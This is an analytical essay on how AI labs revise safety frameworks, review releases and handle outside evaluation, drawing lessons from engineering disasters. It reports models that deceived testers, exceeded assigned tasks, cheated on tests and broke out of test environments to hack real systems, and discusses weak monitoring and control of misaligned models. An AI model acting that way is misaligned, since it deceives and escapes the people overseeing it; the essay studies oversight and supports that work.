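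According to the review, the new version is better overall than the old one, but the new governance section is thin and the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. That makes it hard to establish who approved the change.

The public explanation was also brief. Google DeepMind had issued a press release for each of the three earlier versions, but for version 3.1 it only updated an existing post by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who had described the framework's third version as an evidence-based attempt to stay ahead of emerging risks. Tightening a rule needs less justification than loosening one, but readers would still benefit from knowing which evidence prompted the change.

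### Learning from experience or lowering the bar

A lab may revise its safety framework because it has learned something, because the framework has become inconvenient, or both. OpenAI called its own 2023 thresholds "speculative" and expected to refine them. Early rules can be too strict as well as too lenient, and a company that keeps an unworkable rule may end up ignoring it. The less charitable explanation is that a threshold doesn't restrict a lab while its models are far below it, and that the lab relaxes it once a valuable model is about to reach it.

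The timing of revisions to safety commitments offers some evidence that cost influences them. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of models so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic thus changed the rule when the original version was about to become expensive, though the change may have been correct, since stopping a skilled employee from stealing a model is very difficult. OpenAI published its 2025 revision when, by its own account, no model had yet reached a severe level of risk but it was "on the cusp" of systems that would. This timing doesn't prove that cost drove the changes, because people also learn most about a threshold as they approach it.

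A lab that revises its rules because it has learned something, rather than to cut costs, should find some rules too weak and others too strict. OpenAI's 2025 thresholds moved in both directions, which counts against the simplest version of the charge, that labs only loosen their rules. The size of each change also matters, because a lab could tighten several rules that cost little to follow and loosen the one that would have stopped a profitable model.

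A lab's stated reason for relaxing a safety rule is more informative if it would still make sense without competitors. "This test measured the wrong ability" would be a reason to change a test even if the lab had no rivals. The argument that "our rivals will not wait" may still be right, but it concerns the disadvantage of keeping a rule when others don't, rather than whether the rule was needed for safety.

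The best evidence would be a comparison like the one for Anthropic's classifiers. For a year after each revision, a lab could apply both the old and new rules to every model and publish the results. If both rules led to the same decisions, or the new rule caught dangers that the old one missed, that would support the view that the revision reflected learning. If models repeatedly failed the old rule but passed the new one, the lab would need to show what other protection had replaced the old rule. Applying both rules would cost little where the old tests still exist.

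In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development, and announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. So far it has added requirements, including wider monitoring and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make that a rule. The Preparedness Framework's most expensive promise is its 2025 instruction to halt development at the Critical level, so any change to that wording will need the clearest explanation.

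## Release decisions, outside review and dissent at AI labs in 2026

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level at which a model can attack many well-defended systems. That month, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards, and then cancelled the next version. Events that autumn also showed how much outside reviewers, dissenting staff and new laws could do when people doubted a lab's judgement.

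### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

A release gate is a condition that a product must meet before its maker puts it into service. OpenAI applied one to GPT-6.1 Astra while it was releasing models rapidly. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna within a few weeks. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, and observers expected it to be much better at working without human help.

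On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the launch, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond the tasks people gave it without checking with them. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), described the tests as alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

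OpenAI therefore based its decision to stop the release on its own tests. Jain explained the decision publicly, but the company's framework gives the final say to its leaders, who would also have to explain the lost revenue to investors.

The direct losses were probably modest. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned and had GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The company also lost whatever it had spent training a model it never sold. Its wider safety measures may have cost more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that tighter security in OpenAI's research systems caused "significant costs and delays". In August the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's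 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The best-documented changes between the two models are in OpenAI's procedures. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, sets out protections for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI confines models to sandboxes, or sealed-off computer environments. When its own staff start using a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. When it releases a model publicly, it adds safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour at scale.

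Good procedures make a safe model more likely, but they don't establish that GPT-6.2 no longer had the behaviors that made GPT-6.1 fail its tests. The most useful evidence would be both models' scores on those tests, along with the pass mark OpenAI used in September, because readers could then tell whether the model had improved or OpenAI had changed its standard.

The release check worked, and OpenAI deserves credit for giving up a finished product in a very competitive month. But this was one of the easier cases for a lab. A model that lies to its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so safety and commercial interest both favored withholding it. GPT-6 Astra was a harder case because customers wanted the ability that made it dangerous. OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough and released the model.

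A release gate also doesn't restrict how a company uses a model internally. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released either. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as in its products. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI published a proposal for safety documents during training, in which it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". For now, the company's leaders decide whether a gate applies and whether a model has passed it, and the gate blocked GPT-6.1's release because they chose to enforce it.

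### Anthropic's risk report

In February, Anthropic promised to publish regular Risk Reports in place of its general commitment to pause. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the 186-page August report covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and AI help with chemical and biological weapons. The report makes a fairly formal argument only about the first.

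Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that argument on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use to do harm unnoticed. Others are that the misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely. Anthropic is less confident in its defences, which it considers only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from a model that was misaligned across the board. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claims that such a model is unlikely to exist or to be able to hide what it was doing.

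Anthropic supports its claim that hidden misalignment is very unlikely with four lines of evidence, none of which it treats as strong enough alone. They are its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, its examination of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. Combining them is reasonable as long as they don't all fail for the same reason. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

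According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk from misalignment from "very low" in its February report to "low" in a later one. The later report also disclosed that the bioweapon filters had been missing for 11 months from the systems Anthropic's contractors used. A company that cared only about its image would probably have left that out.

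### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work as relatively lightweight. They read Anthropic's internal version of the report but did not examine the company's systems.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and after reading them the reviewers thought the company's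 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So a member of the public with only the published report would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring. METR corrected that view, which was useful even though the examples stayed private.

METR agreed mainly because it considered the models too weak to cause a catastrophe. That reason will become less reassuring if Anthropic succeeds in making its models stronger, as it is trying to do. Limited capability is also hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5, one of the models in the August report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information before saying so with confidence.

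Two more METR reviews appeared on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold in July. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report, which makes an outside opinion on where that threshold lies especially useful. Although METR could publish its opinion, it could not make Anthropic act on it.

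The other review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, because publishing that information could speed up the race that worries METR. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that had several plausible interpretations.

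Preparing material for an outside reviewer can itself uncover problems. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff found a fourth in August while gathering transcripts for METR, the outside reviewer. The first search had missed a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

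All four break-ins resulted from a setup error in tests built by one outside partner. The tests were connected to the internet, but the models were told they had no access. Anthropic's staff might have found the fourth case eventually, but a deadline for handing records to someone else gave them a reason to look again.

### Who controls access and payment

METR's terms with Anthropic changed considerably during the autumn.

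| METR review | Evidence METR used | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | 10 working days with the model, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit METR's summary |
| Misalignment risk, 20 October | Internal version of the Risk Report | Could veto the review or redact any of it |
| AI research, 5 November | Internal report and extensive other private data | Could redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

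Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything in the October review. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept all its conclusions. In November, Anthropic had narrower powers but used them much more heavily, probably because METR had seen far more by then.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company almost like employees. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR had begun using its internal systems on roughly the same terms as its own risk assessment team. The company gave up its veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026).

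Anthropic did not pay for METR's work on Mythos 5.1, according to METR (2026). This avoids the conflict of interest that certifiers had when the makers of Grenfell's cladding paid their fees. But METR still needs Anthropic's consent to see internal documents, and a harsh verdict might make that consent harder to get next time.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can withdraw any authority it has granted METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside from that client's audit.

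Gyges is right that the reviewers lack authority. Amodei had compared the arrangement with the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't remove them. The argument that the reviewers are too close to Anthropic is weaker. A reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic is unlikely to have called its evidence "far from adequate", and people with no ties to AI companies would struggle to understand the systems they were reviewing. It would be better to have several reviewers with different ties.

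OpenAI has started to embed outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, introduces assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols cover dispute resolution, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. But METR now works inside both companies, so any blind spot in its methods would affect both.

So far, outside review has worked because the labs chose to allow it. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, so nobody knows how a lab would respond if embedded reviewers told it, a week before a launch, that the risk was high.

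### The dismissals at OpenAI

A reviewer also depends on staff who are willing to talk. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a company investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

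The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be partly right. AI labs hold secrets that rivals and governments would like to steal, and employees who work with outsiders still have to follow the rules on what they can share. But other employees decide whether to speak up based on what they think happened to these three. If they conclude that a careless message to an evaluator could end their career, they will say less, whatever OpenAI intended.

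An independent investigation could settle much of this by establishing what information the three shared, which rule that broke, and whether OpenAI had fired people for similar breaches unrelated to safety. The last point would reveal the most, because a company can apply a genuine rule unevenly. The public has only the two accounts. About five weeks later, OpenAI published rules for its embedded assessors. These at least cover conversations between assessors and employees, which should make it clearer what staff may tell METR.

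### The resignations

Other staff left by choice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported a surge of public attention to the risks. It also quoted Evan Hubinger, a much more senior employee who had stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

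By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowing down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier gives that reply some support. But one cancellation doesn't refute a complaint about the company's whole culture, and Robinson was unusually well placed to see how OpenAI turned its test results into public documents.

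On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged more people to quit AI labs in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Someone who leaves can speak more freely and no longer helps to build the next model. But the lab has one fewer person who might notice a bad test result and insist on discussing it. The Navy's submarine programme relies on such people and gives them the power to stop a certification. AI labs have not given most of their safety staff similar power, which makes leaving more attractive.

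Former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were able to warn the public, so this protection partly held. Hubinger's remarks suggest that a senior employee at Anthropic could also voice serious fears and keep the job. It is much less clear whether junior researchers at either company can object to a particular release and stay, and the dispute at OpenAI will have made some of them doubt it.

### What the law requires

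California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that covers the most capable AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect before New York's law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
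| Safety framework | Must publish and follow it | Must publish and follow it | Under the code of practice, full version to the Commission and a public summary if needed |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Staff who report danger | Protects those who work on serious risks | Leaves this to the state's general labour law | EU whistleblower rules apply |
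| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power over a release | None | None | Commission can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and disclose in it how far outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to use any. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. If they make a material change to their safety framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. That rule would have been useful in 2025, when both OpenAI and Anthropic revised their frameworks.

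Most of the incidents that labs must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, might therefore not have to be reported. The EU's code of practice would be more demanding in a comparable case, since it asks for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

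SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken SB 53. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done about the report.

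The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR. Someone in Korbak's position might therefore have been safer writing to the attorney general than talking to the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to review its work. Adding evaluators to the list would close this gap, at least where the company has already agreed to share information with them.

The fines are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that SB 53's main duties cover, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue, while a penalty of 3% of turnover would be $15 million. The leading labs have far more revenue, so $1 million is an even smaller share of theirs.

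### Frameworks written for regulators

California law holds a large developer to its published framework, so the developer has a reason to put less in it. Critics accuse Anthropic of doing so. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that the company had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding rules on its internal use of models. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended both the added framework and the February revision as necessary for flexibility.

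OpenAI has two documents as well. On 28 May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the California law and the EU's code. It still bases its own decisions on the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that OpenAI says may go beyond legal requirements. There is a sensible case for keeping the two separate, since a lab would set fewer ambitious goals if it could be fined for missing them. But the separation may also mean that no regulator enforces the promise that matters most to the public, which is to halt at the Critical level. SB 53 offers some protection because its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers public statements outside the compliance document.

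The state laws may not last in their present form. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic sent to Congress would have overridden significant parts of them in favour of federal rules. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better, and pointed out that it had helped to pass SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and had argued for a stronger version. New York had already weakened its RAISE Act by then. The version its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended version dropped that ban.

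### The European investigations

The European Commission is the only one of the three authorities with power over a model's availability. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers, as The Next Web explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Developers don't need the Commission's approval before a launch, so its power is closer to that of ordering a product recall.

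The Commission may soon use some of these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

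Some lawyers think these incidents fall outside the AI Act, which exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The fourth break-in that Anthropic disclosed, for example, happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released in February. All four break-ins also happened before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

The Commission has a reasonable answer to the first objection. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code of practice, which calls for them to assess and limit risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If the exemption covered everything before launch, a lab could owe Europeans less care while testing its most dangerous model than after adding safeguards and selling it. A court might still read the exemption that way, and then only the companies' own rules would apply during the stage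 when their agents have so far done the most damage.

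## What the cases share and where they differ

No investigator has yet traced a disaster to a test or safeguard that an AI lab cut to save money. The evidence on how such savings cause harm comes from six older cases. The link between the saving and the failure is strong in only two of them, Tacoma and Grenfell.

| Case | Protection removed | Saving | Who approved it | Who could have objected | Years to failure | Causal link |
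|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma Narrows Bridge | Deep, open trusses | $4 million | Washington State and its federal funders | The lender's reviewer, who deferred to the designer | About 2 | Strong |
| Boston tunnel ceiling | Lighter panels | $65 million projected, whole project | State highway and turnpike authorities | Federal Highway Administration, which had asked for savings | 11 | Weak, since the wrong glue was the main cause |
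| New Orleans floodwalls | Longer steel piles | Up to about $100 million | Army Corps of Engineers | An outside board, abolished in 1978 | 16 | Probable at London Avenue, unclear at 17th Street |
| Grenfell Tower | Zinc honeycomb panels | £293,368 | The tenant management organisation | The fire engineer and building control | 3 | Strong, alongside dishonest marketing and weak rules |
| V-22 Osprey | 70 of 103 planned test conditions | Unpublished | Navy programme managers | Navy and Pentagon testers | At most 3 | Plausible but unproven |
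| Nimrod XV230 | Chief engineer, inspectors and safety reviews | Part of a £1.9 billion target | Ministry of Defence | The engineers and inspectors whose posts it cut | 6 | Probable but indirect |

The amount a design change saves is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The change at Grenfell saved the smallest known sum in the table, and 72 people died there. In most of the cases, somebody could have objected to the change but had no power to stop it. Grenfell's building control officers had that power but never examined the wall properly.

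### Four recurring steps

Four steps recur, though only New Orleans, Grenfell and the Nimrod have all of them.

| Case | Visible saving, invisible risk | Function left off the list | Check that shared the project's incentives | Success read as spare margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma | Yes | Resisting twisting in wind | No | Partly |
| Boston | Yes | Holding a load for years | Yes | No |
| New Orleans | Yes | Holding back water after the wall leans | Yes | Yes |
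| Grenfell | Yes | Resisting fire | Yes | Yes |
| Osprey | Yes, mainly in time | No | Partly | No |
| Nimrod | Yes | Making officers defend an aircraft's safety | Yes | Yes |

Every safe cut also produces a visible saving, so that step can't help a reviewer tell which cuts are dangerous. The other three steps are more useful, but each has exceptions.

At Tacoma, the outside reviewer worked for the lender, which had good reason to want a sound bridge. His incentives differed from the designer's, but he accepted the same theory, so paying him from a different budget would have changed nothing. The Osprey's managers knew what their tests were for, because the heavy, slow flights were in the plan until they deleted them. A better analysis of functions would not have saved those tests, but requiring someone else to approve deletions might have.

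Boston and the Osprey also lacked a long run of success. Workers had struggled with the first Boston ceiling from the start, and the Osprey was new. An organisation can therefore cut too far even when it has no good record to make it complacent.

### Drift and the normalisation of deviance

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, tried to explain why organisations move towards accidents without anyone deciding to take more risk. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes people at work as moving within three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers push for efficiency and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures lead towards the safety boundary.

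Layers of protection can hide this movement. If a system has three barriers and somebody weakens one, no accident follows, so nobody learns that the other two now matter more. Rasmussen gave the example of a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. People responsible for the vessel, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had each tried to work efficiently, and none could easily see how their choices combined.

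This account best fits the Nimrod case, where the ministry had more than 900 savings initiatives and no one added up their effects. It fits Tacoma less well, because a single redesign removed most of the deck's stiffness at once. The theory is also hard to disprove. Rasmussen argued that if people had prevented the immediate cause of such an accident, another cause would very likely have set it off later, and no one can go back and test that. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation shows that the theory is coherent, but not that real organisations behave this way.

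Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise near it, rather than simply add margin. He thought people would adapt to a wider margin by using it up, and that working close to a known boundary might be safer than relying on a large margin that decays unpredictably. Anthropic's measurements of its cheaper classifiers come close to making the boundary visible, since the team could see how much protection each design gave. The RAF had no comparable measure of what it lost with each inspector it removed.

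The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied how experts become used to warnings, coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" for what happened at NASA before it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas had been eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for this erosion. Engineers added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to accept the problem, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In *System Effects*, Vaughan found the same pattern in NASA's response to the foam that fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia 17 years later.

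NASA's engineers grounded the shuttle when a threat was clear, such as a cracked fuel duct. The O-ring and foam problems were ambiguous, because a flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, which seemed to confirm that the latest fix had worked. Eventually the damage became so frequent that it looked like normal performance. NASA's four-tier review before each launch did not help, because the upper tiers relied on the project engineers' own analysis. Staff had also followed all the rules, and Vaughan thinks this made them more confident that the shuttle was safe.

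Her account explains Boston's slipping anchors better than the choice of panels in the 1995 study. The companies saw the anchors move, replaced them, watched the new ones pass a test and carried on. Her account does not fit Grenfell well, because the tower had no series of small cladding fires for people to get used to.

AI labs have a growing number of warnings, including agents that cheat on tests or exceed their instructions. If labs disclose such behaviour with each release and no catastrophe follows, the next disclosure may seem less alarming. However, OpenAI treated deception as a reason to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which is evidence against this.

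### When more checks reduce safety

Rasmussen and Vaughan both give reasons to worry when protections disappear. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned that adding protections can also backfire. His 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* examined the rush to add guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Sagan described three ways extra guards could make a site less safe. First, any new guard might be working for the attackers. Sagan treated this as a common-mode error, his term for a common-cause failure. Second, guards might shirk because they expect their colleagues to act. Third, managers who feel well protected might overcompensate by taking more risks.

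In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that Sagan's conclusion depends on the numbers assumed. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's chance by 0.85 or 0.95 for each guard added. If an attack succeeds only when every guard fails, the three assumptions give very different results.

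| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With Sagan's numbers, adding a third guard makes security slightly worse, and adding a sixth makes it much worse. With the mildest assumption, more guards keep helping. Bunn pointed out that no public data could show which assumption was right, and that extra guards can also make each one more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would run from an attack because they felt outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires* (2008) and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation can't supply the missing data.

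Shirking is the mechanism that most clearly matches these cases. At Grenfell the architect, the builder, the cladding contractor and the council's inspector each had a reason to think somebody else was checking the panels. A fifth checker with the same reason to rely on others would probably have reassured the other four without checking any more carefully than they did. The Navy's submarine programme avoids much of this problem by giving each office a different job and requiring people to sign for their own work.

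Sagan's argument gives reviewers a legitimate reason to remove a duplicate check, as long as the remaining checker knows that nobody else will catch a mistake. The RAF apparently didn't make sure of this when it cut its own flight safety staff and relied on a new joint centre.

### How often cost reviews do no harm

People study these six cases because something failed, which makes cost cutting look more dangerous than it usually is. A fair estimate of the risk would also count the cost cuts that caused no trouble. Only the Boston change came from a formal value engineering study. Rydon used the term "value engineering" at Grenfell, and the other four cases involved ordinary design, budget or schedule decisions, which nobody keeps a count of.

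For American highways, at least, the Federal Highway Administration publishes figures. Its *FY 2022 Value Engineering Summary Report* lists 373 studies. States approved 1,052 of the 2,562 recommendations, and total savings, including those from changes that contractors proposed, were $1.42 billion. The *FY 2014 Value Engineering Accomplishment Report* lists 215 studies and 697 approved recommendations. Between 2009 and 2013, states approved 6,201 recommendations and saved about $7.2 billion, or 5% of project costs, according to a National Academies report.

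Most of this work is unremarkable. The Federal Highway Administration's *Value Engineering Enhances Quality and Savings in Florida and Virginia Highway Construction* (2024) describes recommendations to adjust the width of road shoulders and rearrange alignments. Some studies raise costs, and Maryland's approved recommendations in 2022 did so by about $754,000. Studies also vary widely in effort. Missouri's 117 studies that year cost about $1,200 each, and California's 68 cost about $69,000 each.

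If states have approved about 1,000 recommendations a year since 1995, the total is roughly 30,000. If the Boston ceiling were the only fatal failure among them, the rate would be about one in 30,000. Even in that case, the heavier panels were not the main cause. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody searches for failures systematically and many of the structures are still young. But the estimate is enough to show that value engineering doesn't usually lead to disaster.

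The cases do not settle whether cost-cutting design reviews are worth the risk. At the 2022 average of about $1.3 million each, 30,000 approved recommendations would save about $38 billion. These savings arrive steadily, but the losses may come in a few enormous events that an average over ordinary years can leave out. The New Orleans floodwall design saved about $100 million at most and contributed to flooding that cost billions.

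Lesser defects are even harder to count. In 2005 the Transportation Research Board's *Value Engineering Applications in Transportation* found that agencies still needed a common way to measure the benefits of their changes. Ten years later the National Academies surveyed agencies and found that they had trouble getting feedback from construction. The annual federal figures cover costs, recommendations and savings, but not later defects.

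The evidence that value engineering often causes harm is also poor. Contractor's *Value Engineering Survey Shows Downside to Cost Driven Decisions* (2013) reports a survey of plumbing engineers in which 73% of value engineering changes had reduced the quality of the finished project. A pipe manufacturer with an obvious interest in discouraging cheaper substitutes publicised that result. IIBEC's *Value Engineering Gone Bad* describes a change to balcony waterproofing that led to expensive repairs, but one example doesn't show how often such changes cause harm.

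A random sample would be much better. If inspectors checked 300 approved changes after ten years and found no harm, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all approved changes had caused any.

The existing figures also weaken the case for treating a neglected function, one of the recurring steps, as a warning sign. The National Academies' researchers read 40 value engineering studies and found that about 63% either did not use function analysis correctly or did not use it to generate ideas. One team spent two days on a $1.5 billion tunnel project in Virginia. If reviewers often neglect functions and disasters are rare, a neglected function is usually harmless. Neglect becomes dangerous when the function keeps people alive and nothing else performs it.

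Federal auditors have paid more attention to savings that states turned down. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Value Engineering in the Federal-Aid Highway Program* (2007) estimated that 28 states had missed $789 million in savings over four years by approving a smaller share of recommendations than the national average of 44.4%. The estimate assumes that the rejected ideas were as good as the accepted ones. The auditors wanted a senior state official to sign off before a state rejected any large saving, which is a sensible guard against laziness. The summary of their proposed policy changes does not require the same sign-off for accepting one.

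Short tests of AI models probably have a similar record. Outside groups had about a week to test many of the leading models released since 2024, and none of those releases has led to a known catastrophe. But METR attributes the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities, so the lack of known catastrophes so far is poor evidence about stronger models.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

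An engineer can calculate a bridge's load and look up the margin that a code requires. AI labs have no agreed unit for load or margin, so nobody can say that a lab has cut a model's margin by 20%. This makes safety factors hard to apply to AI. It also means that reviewers at AI labs don't have a required minimum, like the one in a building code, to hold a design to.

Nuclear security offers a partial solution to this problem. As Bunn explains, American regulators define a "design basis threat", the number and skill of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat, and then send mock attackers to test the site. The EU's code of practice similarly describes the attackers that a lab's security must stop from stealing its AI models. Regulators could also write definitions like these for misuse. It would be harder to write one for a misaligned model, because nobody knows what it would try.

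Labs also replace their products within months, which leaves no close equivalent to the anchor that took seven years to creep out of a roof. But a lab carries its test methods, classifiers and habits from one model to the next, so a blind spot can last much longer than any single model.

A company can withdraw software far more easily than a landlord can strip the cladding from a tower, which justifies accepting some risks with a chatbot that nobody would accept in a bridge. But withdrawal works only if the company notices the problem and still controls every copy. It also can't undo harm already done, as when OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face.

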